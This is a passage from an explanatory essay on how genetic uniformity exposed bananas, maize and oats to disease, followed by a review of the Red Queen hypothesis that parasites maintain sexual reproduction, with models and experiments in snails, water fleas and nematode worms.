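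*Worse Comes to Worst* explains that some strains of *Fusarium oxysporum* that attack bananas are more closely related to strains that attack other crops than to one another. Unrelated strains within a race may have evolved the ability to infect the same varieties separately, or gained it through gene transfer. The fungus probably evolved alongside wild bananas in the region where both originated. TR4 may therefore have been able to kill Cavendish bananas before anyone grew them on a large scale, although separate ancestry alone doesn't prove this. Either way, large plantations of one susceptible clone gave TR4 far more plants to infect.

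Cavendish has also produced some useful variation. Researchers at the Taiwan Banana Research Institute collected shoots from plants that seemed less affected, grew thousands of plantlets from them and tested the most promising in contaminated soil. Their first resistant Cavendish was planted for harvest in 1992, and six more followed. Lee reports resistance of 80 to 90% for one of these variants and attributes it to the loss of genes. More than 80% of Taiwan's banana farms are still infected, but the island still grows bananas. A clone can contain mutants worth selecting, but people had to search for them, and the first took 25 years to reach harvest.

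None of the replacements fully solves the problem. A Chinese variety, Zhongre No. 1, resists the fungus TR4 but can still become infected and spread it. TR4 also attacks several kinds of banana besides Cavendish, so mixing in other existing kinds would protect a plantation only if growers chose them for resistance.

### The 1970 maize epidemic

American maize in 1970 was more varied than Cavendish bananas or Lumper potatoes. Seed companies sold many hybrids with different genes in the cell nucleus, but a large share of these hybrids shared one component that a fungus could attack.

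The component came from a labour-saving method. To cross two inbred lines, a company grows them close together and collects seed from one, the seed parent. That seed is hybrid only if the pollen came from the other line. Maize makes pollen in a tassel at the top of the plant, so workers had to remove the tassel from every seed parent before it shed pollen. *A New and Unified Nomenclature for Male Fertility Restorer (RF) Proteins* describes the alternative, a trait called cytoplasmic male sterility. Seed parents with this trait make no working pollen, so workers don't need to remove their tassels. The pollen parent supplies a gene that restores fertility, so the hybrid plants in the farmer's field produce pollen and set grain normally.

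A plant inherits this kind of sterility from its mother, usually through the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have a little DNA of their own. They are in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. In the 1960s American seed companies relied on a single source of the trait, Texas cytoplasm. Breeders could cross a seed parent that had it with any suitable pollen parent, producing different hybrids that all had the same mitochondria. The 70% of farms that the Prospect article describes as growing "the same high-yield variety" were therefore growing different hybrids with the same cytoplasm.

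Americans first reported southern corn leaf blight in 1923, and the strain of the fungus known then, race O, was not very aggressive. In 1970 a previously unseen strain, race T, spread through the fields and, according to Prospect, destroyed more than 15% of the US maize crop. *T-Toxin Virulence Genes* reports that race T differs from race O because it makes a poison called T-toxin.

T-toxin acts on one protein, URF13, which is found in the inner mitochondrial membrane of maize with Texas cytoplasm. Mitochondria produce most of a cell's usable energy by pumping charged particles across this membrane, which creates a voltage that drives the production of the cell's fuel. *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility* explains that URF13 forms pores in the membrane when certain molecules bind to it. When T-toxin binds, charged particles leak through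 the pores, the voltage collapses and the cell dies, leaving dead tissue for the fungus to feed on. Ordinary maize has no URF13, so the toxin does not have this effect on it.

The gene for URF13 arose by accident when recombination within the mitochondrial DNA joined pieces from near two normal genes. About 88% of its sequence comes from a stretch that does not normally code for a protein. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* notes that the same gene causes male sterility, although nobody has worked out exactly how. The protein that made Texas cytoplasm valuable thus also made the plants susceptible to race T and sensitive to methomyl, an insecticide.

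Race T's genome contains about a million more base pairs of DNA than race O's, only a fraction of which encode the machinery for making the toxin. A rust can escape a resistance gene through a much smaller change, the loss of an effector. It is uncertain when race T first arose, but T-toxin gave the fungus its great advantage only on plants with URF13, so selection could favour it strongly only where Texas cytoplasm was common. The maize epidemic therefore illustrates the danger of being common better than the Irish famine does, even if the toxin genes arose before anyone planted Texas cytoplasm.

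American seed companies ended the crisis by returning to ordinary cytoplasm and removing tassels again, and within a few seasons they had enough of this seed to supply farmers. They kept the inbred lines and nuclear genes that decades of breeding had produced. South African breeders also withdrew Texas cytoplasm from their programmes after an outbreak in 1974, and *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal* finds no later reports of the disease there.

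Uniformity explains more of the maize epidemic than of the other two. Race T was no great threat to maize without the shared cytoplasm, and the same hybrids with ordinary cytoplasm would have escaped the worst of the damage. Maize also recovered the fastest, for reasons that had little to do with how varied the crop was in 1970. Ordinary cytoplasm was still available, and maize farmers buy new seed every year. By contrast, banana growers have to replace plants that would otherwise have kept bearing fruit, in soil that may stay infected for decades, and Irish farmers in 1846 had nothing better to plant.

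### Victoria blight of oats

Oat breeders spread one weakness while trying to remove another, susceptibility to crown rust. In 1927 a South American oat called Victoria arrived in North America with a crown rust resistance gene, *Pc2*. *Breeding oat for resistance to the crown rust pathogen Puccinia coronata* lists Tama, Vicland, Vikota and Cedar among the many 1940s varieties that breeders developed with this gene. A different fungus, *Cochliobolus victoriae*, then attacked these varieties. The new disease, Victoria blight, devastated American oat production that decade.

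A plant can stop a rust by killing its own cells around the point of infection, because a rust needs living cells to feed on. The same response helps *C. victoriae*, a relative of the maize fungus, because this fungus feeds on dead tissue. Its toxin, victorin, triggers the plant's defences, including this cell death.

*Death Be Not Proud* describes how this works in thale cress, a small plant that geneticists often study. Victorin acts on the protein LOV1, which belongs to the same broad family as many resistance proteins. The fungus causes disease only in plants that have LOV1. So a gene that presumably evolved to protect the plant from one kind of pathogen makes it susceptible to another.

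It is reasonable to suspect that *Pc2* worked the same way in oats, but the evidence is less direct. *A chromosome-level, fully phased genome assembly of the oat crown rust fungus* still described the link between rust resistance and susceptibility to fungi like *C. victoriae* as a puzzle, and researchers had not yet isolated any resistance gene from oats when it was published. The resistance and the susceptibility might come from one gene or from two that lie very close together, but either way, farmers who planted Vicland got both traits.

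Rust resistance bred from an Australian oat called Bond failed in a more familiar way. As American farmers adopted varieties with Bond ancestry, rust strains that could infect them became common, and by 1953 the resistance was almost worthless. Victoria oats instead suffered from a different fungus, which breeders had not been trying to stop, and every variety given the Victoria gene for crown rust resistance was vulnerable to it. Testing for crown rust could not have revealed this danger, because the gene did protect against that disease.

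## Why parasites may favour sex: the Red Queen hypothesis

When a resistance gene fails in a crop, breeders look for another and cross it in. Wild plants and animals have no breeders, but nearly all reproduce sexually at least some of the time, which gives their offspring new combinations of genes. Only about 0.1% of named animal species are exclusively asexual, and less than 1% of flowering plant species are largely so (Otto 2009, *The Evolutionary Enigma of Sex*). Many biologists think parasites are part of the reason sex is so widespread, because parasites adapt to common genotypes and sex produces new ones. The benefit would have to be large, because sex also has a large disadvantage.

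### The twofold cost of sex

The biologist John Maynard Smith set out this disadvantage of sex in 1971. Suppose a population has 100 males and 100 females, and each female has two surviving offspring, a son and a daughter. One more female then joins them, with a mutation that lets her reproduce without mating. She also has two surviving offspring, but both are daughters with the same ability. The number of asexual females doubles each generation, while there are still 100 sexual females and 100 males. If food and space allow, there are 256 asexual females by the eighth generation, more than all the sexual animals combined. The sexual females are just as fertile, but their numbers don't grow because half their offspring are sons, which can't bear young.

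The cost is not always exactly twofold. Gibson, Delph and Lively (2017), in *The two‐fold cost of sex*, write it as

c = r / s

where s is the proportion of daughters among a sexual female's offspring, and r is the number of surviving offspring an asexual female has for each one that a sexual female has. If s is one half and r is 1, c is 2. If two-thirds of the offspring are daughters, c falls to 1.5. Kobayashi and Hasegawa (2016), in *A female-biased sex ratio reduces the twofold cost of sex*, describe such a case in thrips, which are tiny insects. The cost also falls if asexual females are less fertile or their young less healthy, as they were in five of the ten comparisons in a review that Gibson and colleagues cite. In the parasitic wasp studied in *Is facultative sex the best of both worlds*, sexual females had as many daughters as asexual females did. Fathers who help raise the young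 can reduce the cost too.

Gibson and colleagues measured the cost of sex in a New Zealand freshwater snail, *Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, which has both sexual and asexual females. They put 800 young snails from a lake into each of 24 outdoor tanks, six tanks a year for four years, and left them to breed. The proportion of asexual snails rose from 29% to about 46% in one generation. A twofold cost would raise it to 45%. They estimated the cost at 2.14 (95% confidence interval 1.81 to 2.55).

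If asexual snails double in number relative to sexual snails each generation, they should rise from 29% of a population to 96% in six generations. But sexual snails have persisted in the lake for at least twenty years, and they made up 71% of the young snails that Gibson and colleagues collected there. Something in the lake must offset the asexual snails' advantage. The tanks differed from the lake in several ways. For one, the snails in them could not catch their main parasite, a worm that must pass through a waterbird to complete its life cycle.

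In 1889 August Weismann gave one of the oldest explanations for sex, that it produces varied offspring for natural selection to work on. But varied offspring are not necessarily better. An animal that has survived to breed has a combination of genes that worked, and sex breaks it up. Otto compares such an animal to a poker player who has just won a hand and can either keep it or shuffle it with another winner's cards. Keeping the hand is better unless the rules are about to change. Parasites are a promising explanation for sex because, as they evolve, they can make a combination of genes that worked in one generation fail in the next.

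### Two claims called the Red Queen

The palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen introduced the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973 to explain a pattern of extinction. Fossils suggested to him that, within a given group of organisms, old lineages were as likely to die out as young ones. He reasoned that each species had to keep adapting just to hold its place, because the species around it kept evolving. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

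Evolutionary geneticists later borrowed Van Valen's idea to explain sex, which he had not been trying to do (rpg, *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis*, blog post, 2010). Jaenike proposed the parasite explanation in *A hypothesis to account for the maintenance of sex within populations* (1978), William Hamilton developed it from 1980, and Graham Bell named it after the Red Queen in 1982. *Sexual reproduction as an adaptation to resist parasites (A Review)* (Hamilton, Axelrod and Tanese, 1990) states that where fathers give little help, sexual parents need up to a twofold advantage in average fitness for the explanation to work. Fitness is roughly the number of surviving offspring an individual leaves.

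Van Valen's claim concerns the survival of whole lineages over millions of years, while the claim about sex concerns genotypes within a species over a few generations. Either could be true without the other. From here on, "the Red Queen hypothesis" means the claim about sex.

### Matching alleles and the delayed cycle

The hypothesis requires parasites that infect some host genotypes well and others poorly. Most early models used a rule called matching alleles (an allele is a variant of a gene). Under this rule, the host attacks whatever it recognises as foreign, so a parasite can infect it only by resembling the host's own molecules. In the simulations in *Good vs complementary genes for parasite resistance*, a parasite must match the host exactly at each of two or three genes.

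Under the gene-for-gene rule in flax and wheat, a rust that loses enough effectors can infect every variety in a field. Under matching alleles, no parasite can infect every host, because a change that lets it match one genotype stops it from matching another. Parasites therefore do best by matching common genotypes, and hosts with those genotypes suffer most. The Red Queen hypothesis depends on this negative frequency-dependent selection.

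Parasites need time to adapt, and the delay produces a cycle. The table shows an invented example with two host types, A and B, and two parasite types, one that infects only A and one that infects only B. Infection halves a host's fitness. A host's risk of infection equals the proportion of parasites that match it, and each parasite type multiplies in proportion to the hosts it can infect.

| Generation | Hosts of type A | Parasites that infect type A |
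|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 94% |
| 4 | 43% | 98% |
| 6 | 17% | 95% |
| 8 | 7% | 28% |
| 10 | 16% | under 1% |
| 12 | 43% | under 1% |

By generation 4, A is no longer the more common type, but 98% of the parasites still match it because their ancestors multiplied when A was more common. A therefore keeps declining until it is so scarce that the parasites matching B outnumber those matching A. Then A recovers and B declines. If the parasites adapted instantly, the two types would settle at equal shares.

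Sex can help because it restores combinations of gene variants that have become rare. Suppose resistance depends on two genes with two variants each, which gives four combinations: CD, Cd, cD and cd. Parasites have made CD and cd rare and are now adapting to Cd and cD. A Cd parent and a cD parent can produce CD and cd offspring, which few parasites can infect, while a Cd clone produces only more Cd. *Red Queen Dynamics with Non-Standard Fitness Interactions* describes the general case, in which the cycles leave hosts with harmful associations between gene variants and recombination breaks them up.

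There are doubts about how often real parasites are specific in this way. Agrawal (2006), in *Similarity Selection and the Evolution of Sex*, notes that the gene-for-gene rule has better experimental support than the matching rules. *Temperature Alters Specificity in a Host–Parasite Interaction* raises the further problem that the environment may change which parasites can infect which hosts. If a warm spring changes which genotypes are vulnerable, parasites adapted to last year's common hosts may lose their advantage.

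### How harmful the parasites must be

A toy calculation gives a rough idea of how virulent a parasite must be to repay the cost of sex. Suppose the parasites have caught up with their hosts, so that an individual's risk of infection equals its genotype's share of the population. Infection removes a fraction v of the host's fitness, from 0 for a harmless parasite to 1 for one that kills or sterilises. In a population consisting of a single clone, every individual catches the parasite and fitness is 1 − v. In a sexual population with ten equally common genotypes, the risk is one in ten, so fitness is 1 − 0.1v, and the cost of sex halves it. Sex does better if

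(1 − 0.1v) / 2 > 1 − v

which simplifies to 1.9v > 1, so v must exceed about 0.53. If infection removes 40% of fitness, the clone wins by 0.60 to 0.48. If it removes 70%, sex wins by 0.465 to 0.30.

Adding more sexual genotypes hardly lowers this threshold. With n of them it is n/(2n − 1), which never falls below one half, because sexual hosts that escape infection entirely still have only half the fitness of a healthy clone. Exposure matters more, because even a parasite that kills every host it infects does too little harm to offset the reproductive disadvantage of sex if only half the hosts ever encounter it. In a more detailed simulation by Ashby and King, summarised in *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?*, high diversity likewise could not maintain sex when parasites spread poorly.

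The calculation compares two separate populations. In a mixed population, a new clone starts out rare, so it has few parasites and nearly twice the fitness of its sexual neighbours. With a v of 0.8, it spreads until it makes up about 64% of the population. By then parasites have reduced its fitness to about 0.49, the same as that of the sexual females, so the clone persists without taking over.

### Many clones instead of one

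So far the sexual population has had ten genotypes and the asexual population one. If the asexual population instead has ten equally common clones, its fitness is 1 − 0.1v, twice that of the sexual population, however virulent the parasite is. Even with only two equally common clones, the asexual population has the higher fitness. If the parasite kills every host it infects, the asexual population's fitness is 0.50 and the sexual population's is 0.45, and the gap is larger with milder parasites.

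New clones are also likely to arise. In the mixed population with one clone at 64%, a second clone with a different genotype would be rare and nearly free of parasites, so it would spread too, and the two clones together would completely displace the sexual females. Gibson and colleagues report that asexual lineages of the New Zealand snail arise by mutation from local sexual ones, and that the lake's asexual population consists of many distinct clones.

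Parasites that attack common genotypes put uniform populations at a disadvantage, but a population can avoid uniformity without sex if it contains enough different clones. This is a serious objection to the Red Queen hypothesis as an explanation of sex. Even if this objection holds, a single widespread clone is still at risk from parasites.

### Models in which parasites select against sex

A separate objection comes from models that follow a gene whose variants change how often their carriers reproduce sexually. In *Species interactions and the evolution of sex*, Otto and Nuismer (2004) used this approach to derive general conditions for many kinds of interaction between species, and found that such interactions "typically select against sex".

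Hosts that survive to breed tend to have gene combinations that resist the current parasites. If the parasites are much the same in the next generation, offspring do best with their parents' combinations, and shuffling does harm. Otto explains that, in models where hosts have a single set of chromosomes, high rates of recombination evolve only if selection on gene combinations reverses direction every two to five generations. If A and B in the table were gene combinations, the table's cycle would be too slow for this, since most parasites match A for seven generations in a row. Slower cycles can still favour a little recombination.

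Fast cycles require strong selection on either the host or the parasite. A parasite that dies whenever it fails to infect can evolve fast enough even when infection harms the host only moderately. Kerstes, Bérénos and colleagues (2012) used a parasite under this kind of strong selection in *Antagonistic experimental coevolution with a parasite increases host recombination frequency*, and their flour beetles evolved more frequent recombination within 11 generations.

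Paired chromosomes further weaken the hypothesis. A host with two different variants of a resistance gene may recognise more kinds of parasite than a host with two copies of the same variant, which would give it an advantage in every generation, whichever parasites are common. A clone passes both variants to all its offspring, but when two hosts with the same two variants mate, on average only half their offspring inherit both. Otto reports that in simulations including both effects, this loss often outweighs the benefit of new combinations across genes, so selection reduces the amount of sex.

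### Infection from the mother

Agrawal replied that these models assume a host is equally likely to encounter any parasite in the population. In nature, young animals and plants often start life near their mothers, and some catch parasites from them directly. A parasite living in the mother can infect her genotype. A daughter produced asexually has the same genotype, so she is vulnerable to it, while a daughter produced sexually may not be.

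Agrawal modelled this by letting each host encounter an average of λ parasites from the general population and φλ from its mother. The risk from the general population rises in proportion to λ. A mother must catch a parasite before she can pass it on, so the effect of maternal infection rises with φλ². This effect is weak when most encounters are random, but it has a disproportionate influence on the evolution of sex because offspring closely resemble their mothers, leaving a great deal of similarity for selection to act on. Selection by parasites from the general population acts on associations between genes, which sex continually breaks up.

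In Agrawal's simulations, parasites selected against sex when hosts encountered them at random. A modest bias toward meeting parasites from the host's own mother could reverse this. In one set of runs, hosts met an average of one parasite from the general population and 0.1 from their mothers, and infection cut fitness by 20%. More sex evolved in 90% of those runs.

In Agrawal's models, mild parasites favoured sex most readily, because mothers with a very virulent infection have few offspring to pass it on to. This is consistent with the toy calculation, where the harm v had to exceed 0.53 to offset the twofold cost of sex, because Agrawal left that cost out. He examined only whether parasites select for or against sex, and thought they were unlikely to offset the cost in full. His argument still helps with the problem of many clones, because an asexual daughter shares her mother's vulnerability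 even if their clone is rare.

### Parasites and harmful mutations together

Sexual populations may also have a long-term advantage over a diverse set of clones. When parasites or chance eliminate a clone, its combination of genes is lost. In a sexual population, those gene variants may survive in different individuals, and recombination can bring them together again. *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* describes this as a way for hosts to "store" genotypes. *The maintenance of sex* adds an older argument from the geneticist Ronald Fisher that a helpful mutation in one clone cannot move to another, so it is lost if a fitter clone takes over.

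Harmful mutations may do more to limit clones. Howard and Lively modelled them together with parasites in 1994, and Otto cites their work as one demonstration that a combination of pressures can favour sex in populations of limited size. Each time parasites reduce a common clone to a few survivors, its least-mutated members may die out by chance, leaving the clone slightly less fit when it becomes common again. Parasites then only have to keep clones from displacing the sexual population until mutations weaken the clones, rather than offset the whole disadvantage of sex in every generation.

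Few biologists now expect parasites to explain sex everywhere. *The advantage of sex* counts the Red Queen as one of five main groups of explanations, and notes that several researchers expect these explanations to reinforce one another. However, *The ecology of sexual reproduction* (Lively and Morran, 2014) judged that parasites had the most support from natural populations of any ecological explanation.

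## Tests of the Red Queen hypothesis in snails, water fleas and worms

The Red Queen hypothesis claims that parasites adapt to common host genotypes, and that this stops asexual females from displacing sexual ones. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second, because parasites could also adapt to common clones in a population without sex, with one clone replacing another indefinitely.

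### Common clones in a New Zealand lake

The best-studied case is the New Zealand snail in which Gibson and colleagues measured the cost of sex. Sexual and asexual snails look alike and often share a lake, but neither can switch to the other's way of reproducing. Lively (2009), in *Antagonistic Coevolution and Sex*, describes the worm that attacks them. The adult worms live in the intestines of ducks, apparently without harming them, and their eggs reach the lake bed in droppings. Snails swallow the eggs as they graze. If a snail's immune system fails to stop the larva that hatches, the larva multiplies, and after about three months hundreds of its offspring fill most of the shell. The snail is left alive but sterile, and the worms mature only if a duck eats it. In some places the worm has sterilised up to 80% of the snails.

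In 1994 several clones were common among the sexual snails in the shallows of Lake Alexandrina, on the South Island. The worm infected these clones less often than expected by chance. When Lively and his colleagues sampled the lake again seven to ten years later, the same clones were much rarer, and a clone that had been rare was now dominant and almost free of infection. Jokela, Dybdahl and Lively report in *The maintenance of sex, clonal dynamics, and host-parasite coevolution* that the once-common clones had become more susceptible to local parasites but not to parasites from elsewhere. The local parasites had therefore become better at infecting these clones, rather than the clones simply becoming weaker.

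In a separate five-year study, *Host-Parasite Coevolution*, Dybdahl and Lively compared infection by the worms with clone frequencies in random samples of snails. They concluded that rare clones had an advantage and that selection lagged behind clone frequencies, as the hypothesis predicts. *Parasite adaptation to locally common host genotypes* reports a cross-infection experiment in which local parasites infected common genotypes significantly more often than rare ones, while parasites from other places did not.

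Many changes in a lake over ten years could cause a clone to decline. Koskella and Lively (2009), in *Evidence for Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection During Experimental Coevolution of a Freshwater Snail*, therefore repeated the test in the laboratory, keeping snails with and without parasites. The genotype most common at the start declined only in the populations with parasites. It also became more susceptible to the parasites coevolving with it.

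### Parasites from the past and the future

Pond mud can preserve a longer record, because water fleas and some of their parasites produce dormant stages that settle in it in layers. Researchers from Leuven in Belgium hatched water fleas from these layers and exposed them to parasites from the same layer, an older one and a younger one. On average, parasites from the water fleas' own layer infected them most often. If parasites had simply become more infectious over the years, those from the younger layer would have done best. The parasites had adapted to their current hosts within a few years, and in doing so had become worse at infecting earlier ones.

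This is strong evidence that parasites track their hosts in nature. It doesn't show that sex protects the hosts. Water fleas normally produce their dormant eggs sexually, so the experiment had no asexual offspring for comparison.

### Repeated genotypes in a Kenyan stream

In *Evidence for persistent multilocus genotypes of Biomphalaria pfeifferi in a natural population*, Oduor, Kariuki and colleagues (2025) studied a snail that carries *Schistosoma mansoni*, a worm that causes schistosomiasis in humans. The snail usually fertilises its own eggs, so genotypes can stay much the same from one generation to the next, although the young are not exact copies of the parent. The researchers collected 502 snails from one stream on six visits over ten months and compared them at 14 variable stretches of DNA. They found 319 genotypes, 26 of which appeared on more than one visit.

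*S. mansoni* infected 52.4% of the 124 snails with these repeated genotypes, but 19.3% of the other 378, whose genotypes were found on only one visit. For all the parasitic flatworms recorded, the infection rates were 83.1% and 29.1%.

Parasites may have adapted to the repeated genotypes, but Oduor and colleagues caution that snails with those genotypes may also live longer and so have more time to become infected. Genotypes may also differ in resistance, or in how well they survive an infection. The repeated genotypes were also concentrated in months with more infection. *S. mansoni* infected none of the snails sampled in November or July but 43% of those sampled in March. If infection had depended only on the month, the rates calculated from the figures for each visit would have been about 33% for the repeated genotypes and 26% for the rest, so timing explains only a small part of the difference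 between the two groups.

The pattern is therefore suggestive, but ten months of samples can't show whether the worms adapted to genotypes after those genotypes became common. The most frequent genotype was still present on the last visit, although 16 of the 17 snails that carried it had flatworms. Oduor and colleagues add that floods may disrupt the population too often for parasites to make sex worthwhile.

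Temperature might also interrupt the cycle by changing which hosts are vulnerable. *Temperature Alters Specificity in a Host–Parasite Interaction* reports an experiment on an asexual roundworm that attacks peanuts. Researchers exposed six clonal lines to bacterial spores from five field soils at 25, 30 and 35°C. At two of these temperatures, how readily the spores attached depended on the pairing of worm line and soil, and the ranking of the pairs changed with temperature. However, attachment is only the first step of infection, and earlier experiments on water fleas and a related bacterium found no such effect.

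### Where sexual snails live

If parasites maintain sex, asexual snails should take over where parasites are scarce. Lively surveyed 62 New Zealand lakes and found more all-female, asexual populations where infection was low, and more sexual snails where it was high. Stream populations showed the same pattern. *Whole-Genome Sequence of Potamopyrgus antipodarum* notes that the proportion of sexual snails varies widely between lakes but is stable within each, so these surveys did not just sample populations at different stages of a rapid asexual takeover.

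The correlation could have other explanations. Infection might be low in asexual populations because asexual snails are more resistant, but Lively reports that clones are on average no more resistant than sexual females. Asexual females might also do well where snails are sparse, because they need no mates, and sparse populations may have fewer parasites.

The snails in Lake Alexandrina form a single population, with no physical barrier between shallow and deep water. About 90% of those at the lake's edge are sexual, compared with fewer than 10% of those living among plants 5 to 6 metres down. Ducks feed in the top 3 metres, so worms in deeper snails rarely reach a duck and leave few descendants. The worms should therefore adapt to the shallow-water snails and not to the deep-water ones.

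To test whether shallow-water snails were simply more susceptible to worms, Lively's group collected shallow-water and deep-water snails from Lake Alexandrina and Lake Kanieri, which lie on opposite sides of the Southern Alps, and exposed all four groups to worm eggs from each lake. Worms from Alexandrina infected Alexandrina's shallow-water snails more than its deep-water ones, but infected Kanieri's two groups equally. Worms from Kanieri likewise infected shallow-water snails more than deep-water ones only when the snails came from Kanieri. The shallow-water snails were therefore not more susceptible in general.

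This is good evidence that worms and snails coevolve in the shallows, but weaker evidence that coevolution is why sex is common there, because food, temperature and predators may also change with depth. Parasites may also favour variety among clones, since surveys of the snail have found both more sexual individuals and more kinds of clone in places with more infection.

Parasites may also affect how sexual snails mate. In *Exposure to parasites increases promiscuity in a freshwater snail*, Soper, King and colleagues (2014) put 17 males and 17 females in each of 24 containers and added duck droppings treated in different ways. Snails exposed to live worm eggs formed more mating pairs, and females had more partners, while bacteria from the droppings had no such effect. This response fits the hypothesis because a female that mates with several males has more varied young. But all the snails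 were sexual, so the experiment could not show whether parasites would help sexual snails compete with clones.

### Sexual and asexual offspring of the same mothers

Water fleas allow a more direct comparison because one female can reproduce both sexually and asexually. For *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites*, Auld, Tinkler and Tinsley (2016) collected females carrying sexual eggs from a Scottish pond in 2013. They hatched these eggs and let the mothers produce asexual daughters, producing 21 families with both kinds of offspring. They then bred the offspring as clones in the laboratory and exposed the descendants to a sterilising bacterium collected from the pond in 2013 or 2014.

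The 2013 bacteria infected the sexual and asexual offspring at similar rates. The 2014 bacteria, which had evolved for another year alongside the pond's water fleas, infected 46% of the asexual offspring but only 15% of the sexual ones. The families most susceptible to the 2013 bacteria were not the most susceptible to the 2014 bacteria, so the bacteria had changed.

One result did not match the prediction. The 2014 bacteria did not infect the asexual offspring more often than the 2013 bacteria did, although they grew better once inside, producing 48% more spores.

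The infection rates also give a rough estimate of the benefit of sex. If infection sterilises its host at once, 85% of the sexual offspring and 54% of the asexual offspring remained fertile, a ratio of about 1.6. That is a large advantage, but offsetting a full twofold cost would take a ratio of 2. With 15% of the sexual offspring infected, the bacterium would have had to infect 57.5% of the asexual ones to reach that ratio. The researchers chose the dose of spores, so the ratio in a pond could be higher or lower. *A Two-Locus System with Strong Epistasis Underlies Rapid Parasite-Mediated Evolution* describes a Swiss pond where the same bacterium infects 70 to 95% of water fleas at the summer peak and cuts an infected animal's remaining reproduction by 80 to 90%.

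In Britain, normally only the sexual eggs of water fleas survive the winter, so sexual and clonal offspring live at different times of year and rarely compete. Sex could therefore persist in the pond even without the bacterium.

Similar comparisons in plants have given conflicting results. Auld and colleagues cite a study of a grass in which sexual offspring reproduced more than asexual ones when planted near their mother, and later work suggested that a virus caused the difference. This resembles the infection from mothers that Agrawal modelled. But a study of wild garlic found that sexual offspring did worse and that selection favoured common genotypes. In fish, *Trematode Diplostomum pseudospathaceum inducing differential immune gene expression* reports more parasites in the clonal form of gibel carp than in the sexual form. Earlier work found that clonal carp with the most common immune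 genes had more parasites than sexual carp.

### Worms that can mate or fertilise themselves

Researchers have used *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny roundworm, to follow competition between two ways of reproducing over many generations while controlling whether the parasite could evolve. None of the studies above did this. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites, which make both eggs and sperm and can fertilise themselves, or "self". Hermaphrodites cannot mate with one another, so outcrossing, or mating between two individuals, requires males.

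About half the young from a mating are male, but almost none from selfing are, so researchers can estimate the outcrossing rate by counting males. If 20% of the worms are male, about 40% of all the worms came from matings. As in Maynard Smith's example, producing males puts outcrossing at a disadvantage because males bear no young. Selfing differs from cloning because it still involves recombination, although a line that selfs for many generations loses most of its genetic variation.

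Morran and colleagues (2011), in *Running with the Red Queen*, exposed worms to a lethal bacterium, *Serratia marcescens*. Populations that could either self-fertilize or outcross outcrossed significantly more when the bacterium coevolved with them. The coevolving bacterium quickly drove populations that could only self-fertilize to extinction, while outcrossing populations survived. A Schooner of Science's *the red queen sex and nematode worms*, a blog post about the experiment, reports that a bacterium that could not evolve raised outcrossing only briefly, before the rate fell back to 20%, the same as in worms never exposed to it. *Sex, death, and the red queen* (2011), a commentary published with the experiment, called the experiment the most definitive support yet for the hypothesis.

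The bacterium in that experiment killed about 90% of the worms, and many natural parasites are milder, so Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023) tested four strains of different virulence in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*. They started each population with about 950 worms that could reproduce only by mating and 50 that could also self-fertilise, and ran the experiment for 24 generations. In the coevolving treatment, they infected each new generation with bacteria taken from dead or dying worms, which favoured strains able to infect the current hosts.

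| Bacterium | Low or medium virulence | High virulence |
|---|---|---|
| Killed by heat | Selfing spread | Selfing spread |
| Alive but unable to evolve | Selfing spread | Selfing spread after a delay |
| Coevolving with the worms | Selfing spread | Selfing stayed rare |

The two kinds of worm could interbreed, so the gene variant that allows selfing could enter many different genotypes. This makes it hard to attribute the variant's failure to spread in the last treatment to bad luck for one vulnerable line. But the strains became less distinct over time. By generation 22, the medium-virulence strain and the two high-virulence strains no longer differed significantly in the deaths they caused, although selfing was still rare only in worms exposed to the high-virulence strains. Early virulence may have decided the outcome, or selfing might have spread in those worms later. Slowinski and colleagues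 say their results support the hypothesis but are not a comprehensive test, because it remains unclear exactly how the bacteria selected against selfing.

Another bacterium had the opposite effect on outcrossing. In *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing*, Masri, Schulte and colleagues (2013) ran two coevolution experiments with *Bacillus thuringiensis*, lasting 48 and 28 generations. In both, populations with the bacterium had fewer males than those without it, and the proportion of males settled at 10 to 20%. Males caught heavier infections, died more often and mated less when exposed to the bacterium. But outcrossed offspring resisted it better than selfed offspring, which may be why males did not disappear, although the researchers also added a few males at regular intervals. So a parasite can give outcrossed offspring an advantage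 and still reduce outcrossing if it harms males enough.

### Other explanations of sex

Whatever maintains sex must act quickly. Lively calculates that the descendants of one asexual female, if unchecked, could replace a sexual population of a million in fewer than 50 generations, so slow changes in climate would come too late to prevent it. Several other hypotheses propose causes that could act fast enough, and they predict different results.

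| Explanation | Why sex would persist | Evidence that would favour it over parasites |
|---|---|---|
| Varied food or habitat | Offspring that differ compete less with one another | Rare genotypes do better even without parasites |
| Changing physical conditions | Some of the varied offspring suit the new conditions | Sex is most common where conditions change most, whatever the level of infection |
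| Interference between genes | Recombination separates helpful variants from harmful ones on the same chromosome | Sexual populations without parasites adapt fast enough to repay the cost |
| Costs of inbreeding, in species that self | Selfed young more often inherit two copies of a harmful variant | Selfing fails to spread even without parasites |
| A useful trait tied to sex | Only sexual eggs survive the winter, for example | Asexual females take over where they can survive the winter |

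The experiments rule out some of these explanations in particular cases. In Koskella and Lively's snails, the common genotype declined only when parasites were present, so competition for food cannot explain the decline. In the worms, selfing spread when the bacterium was dead, so the costs of inbreeding were not enough to preserve outcrossing. The live bacterium that could not evolve acted like a single change in conditions, slowing the spread of selfing only until the worms had adapted. Physical conditions would therefore have to keep changing to have a lasting effect.

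Parasites can also increase the interference between genes by keeping many genes under selection, so recombination has more good variants to separate from bad ones. Slowinski and colleagues suggest that such additional pressures would lower the virulence needed to maintain outcrossing, and that several milder parasites together might maintain it when one alone could not.

A direct test of whether parasites alone can maintain sex would need sexual females competing with many different clones, with and without coevolving parasites. It would also have to track harmful mutations to separate their effect from that of the parasites. The clones must vary because in Lake Alexandrina, parasites reduced the common clones and another clone became dominant.

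## Muller's ratchet and the lifespan of asexual lineages

In 1964 the geneticist Hermann Muller described how harmful mutations could build up in a population without recombination, even one with no enemies. Biologists now call this process Muller's ratchet. It is probably too slow to stop a new clone from displacing its sexual relatives, but it could drive the clone extinct later.

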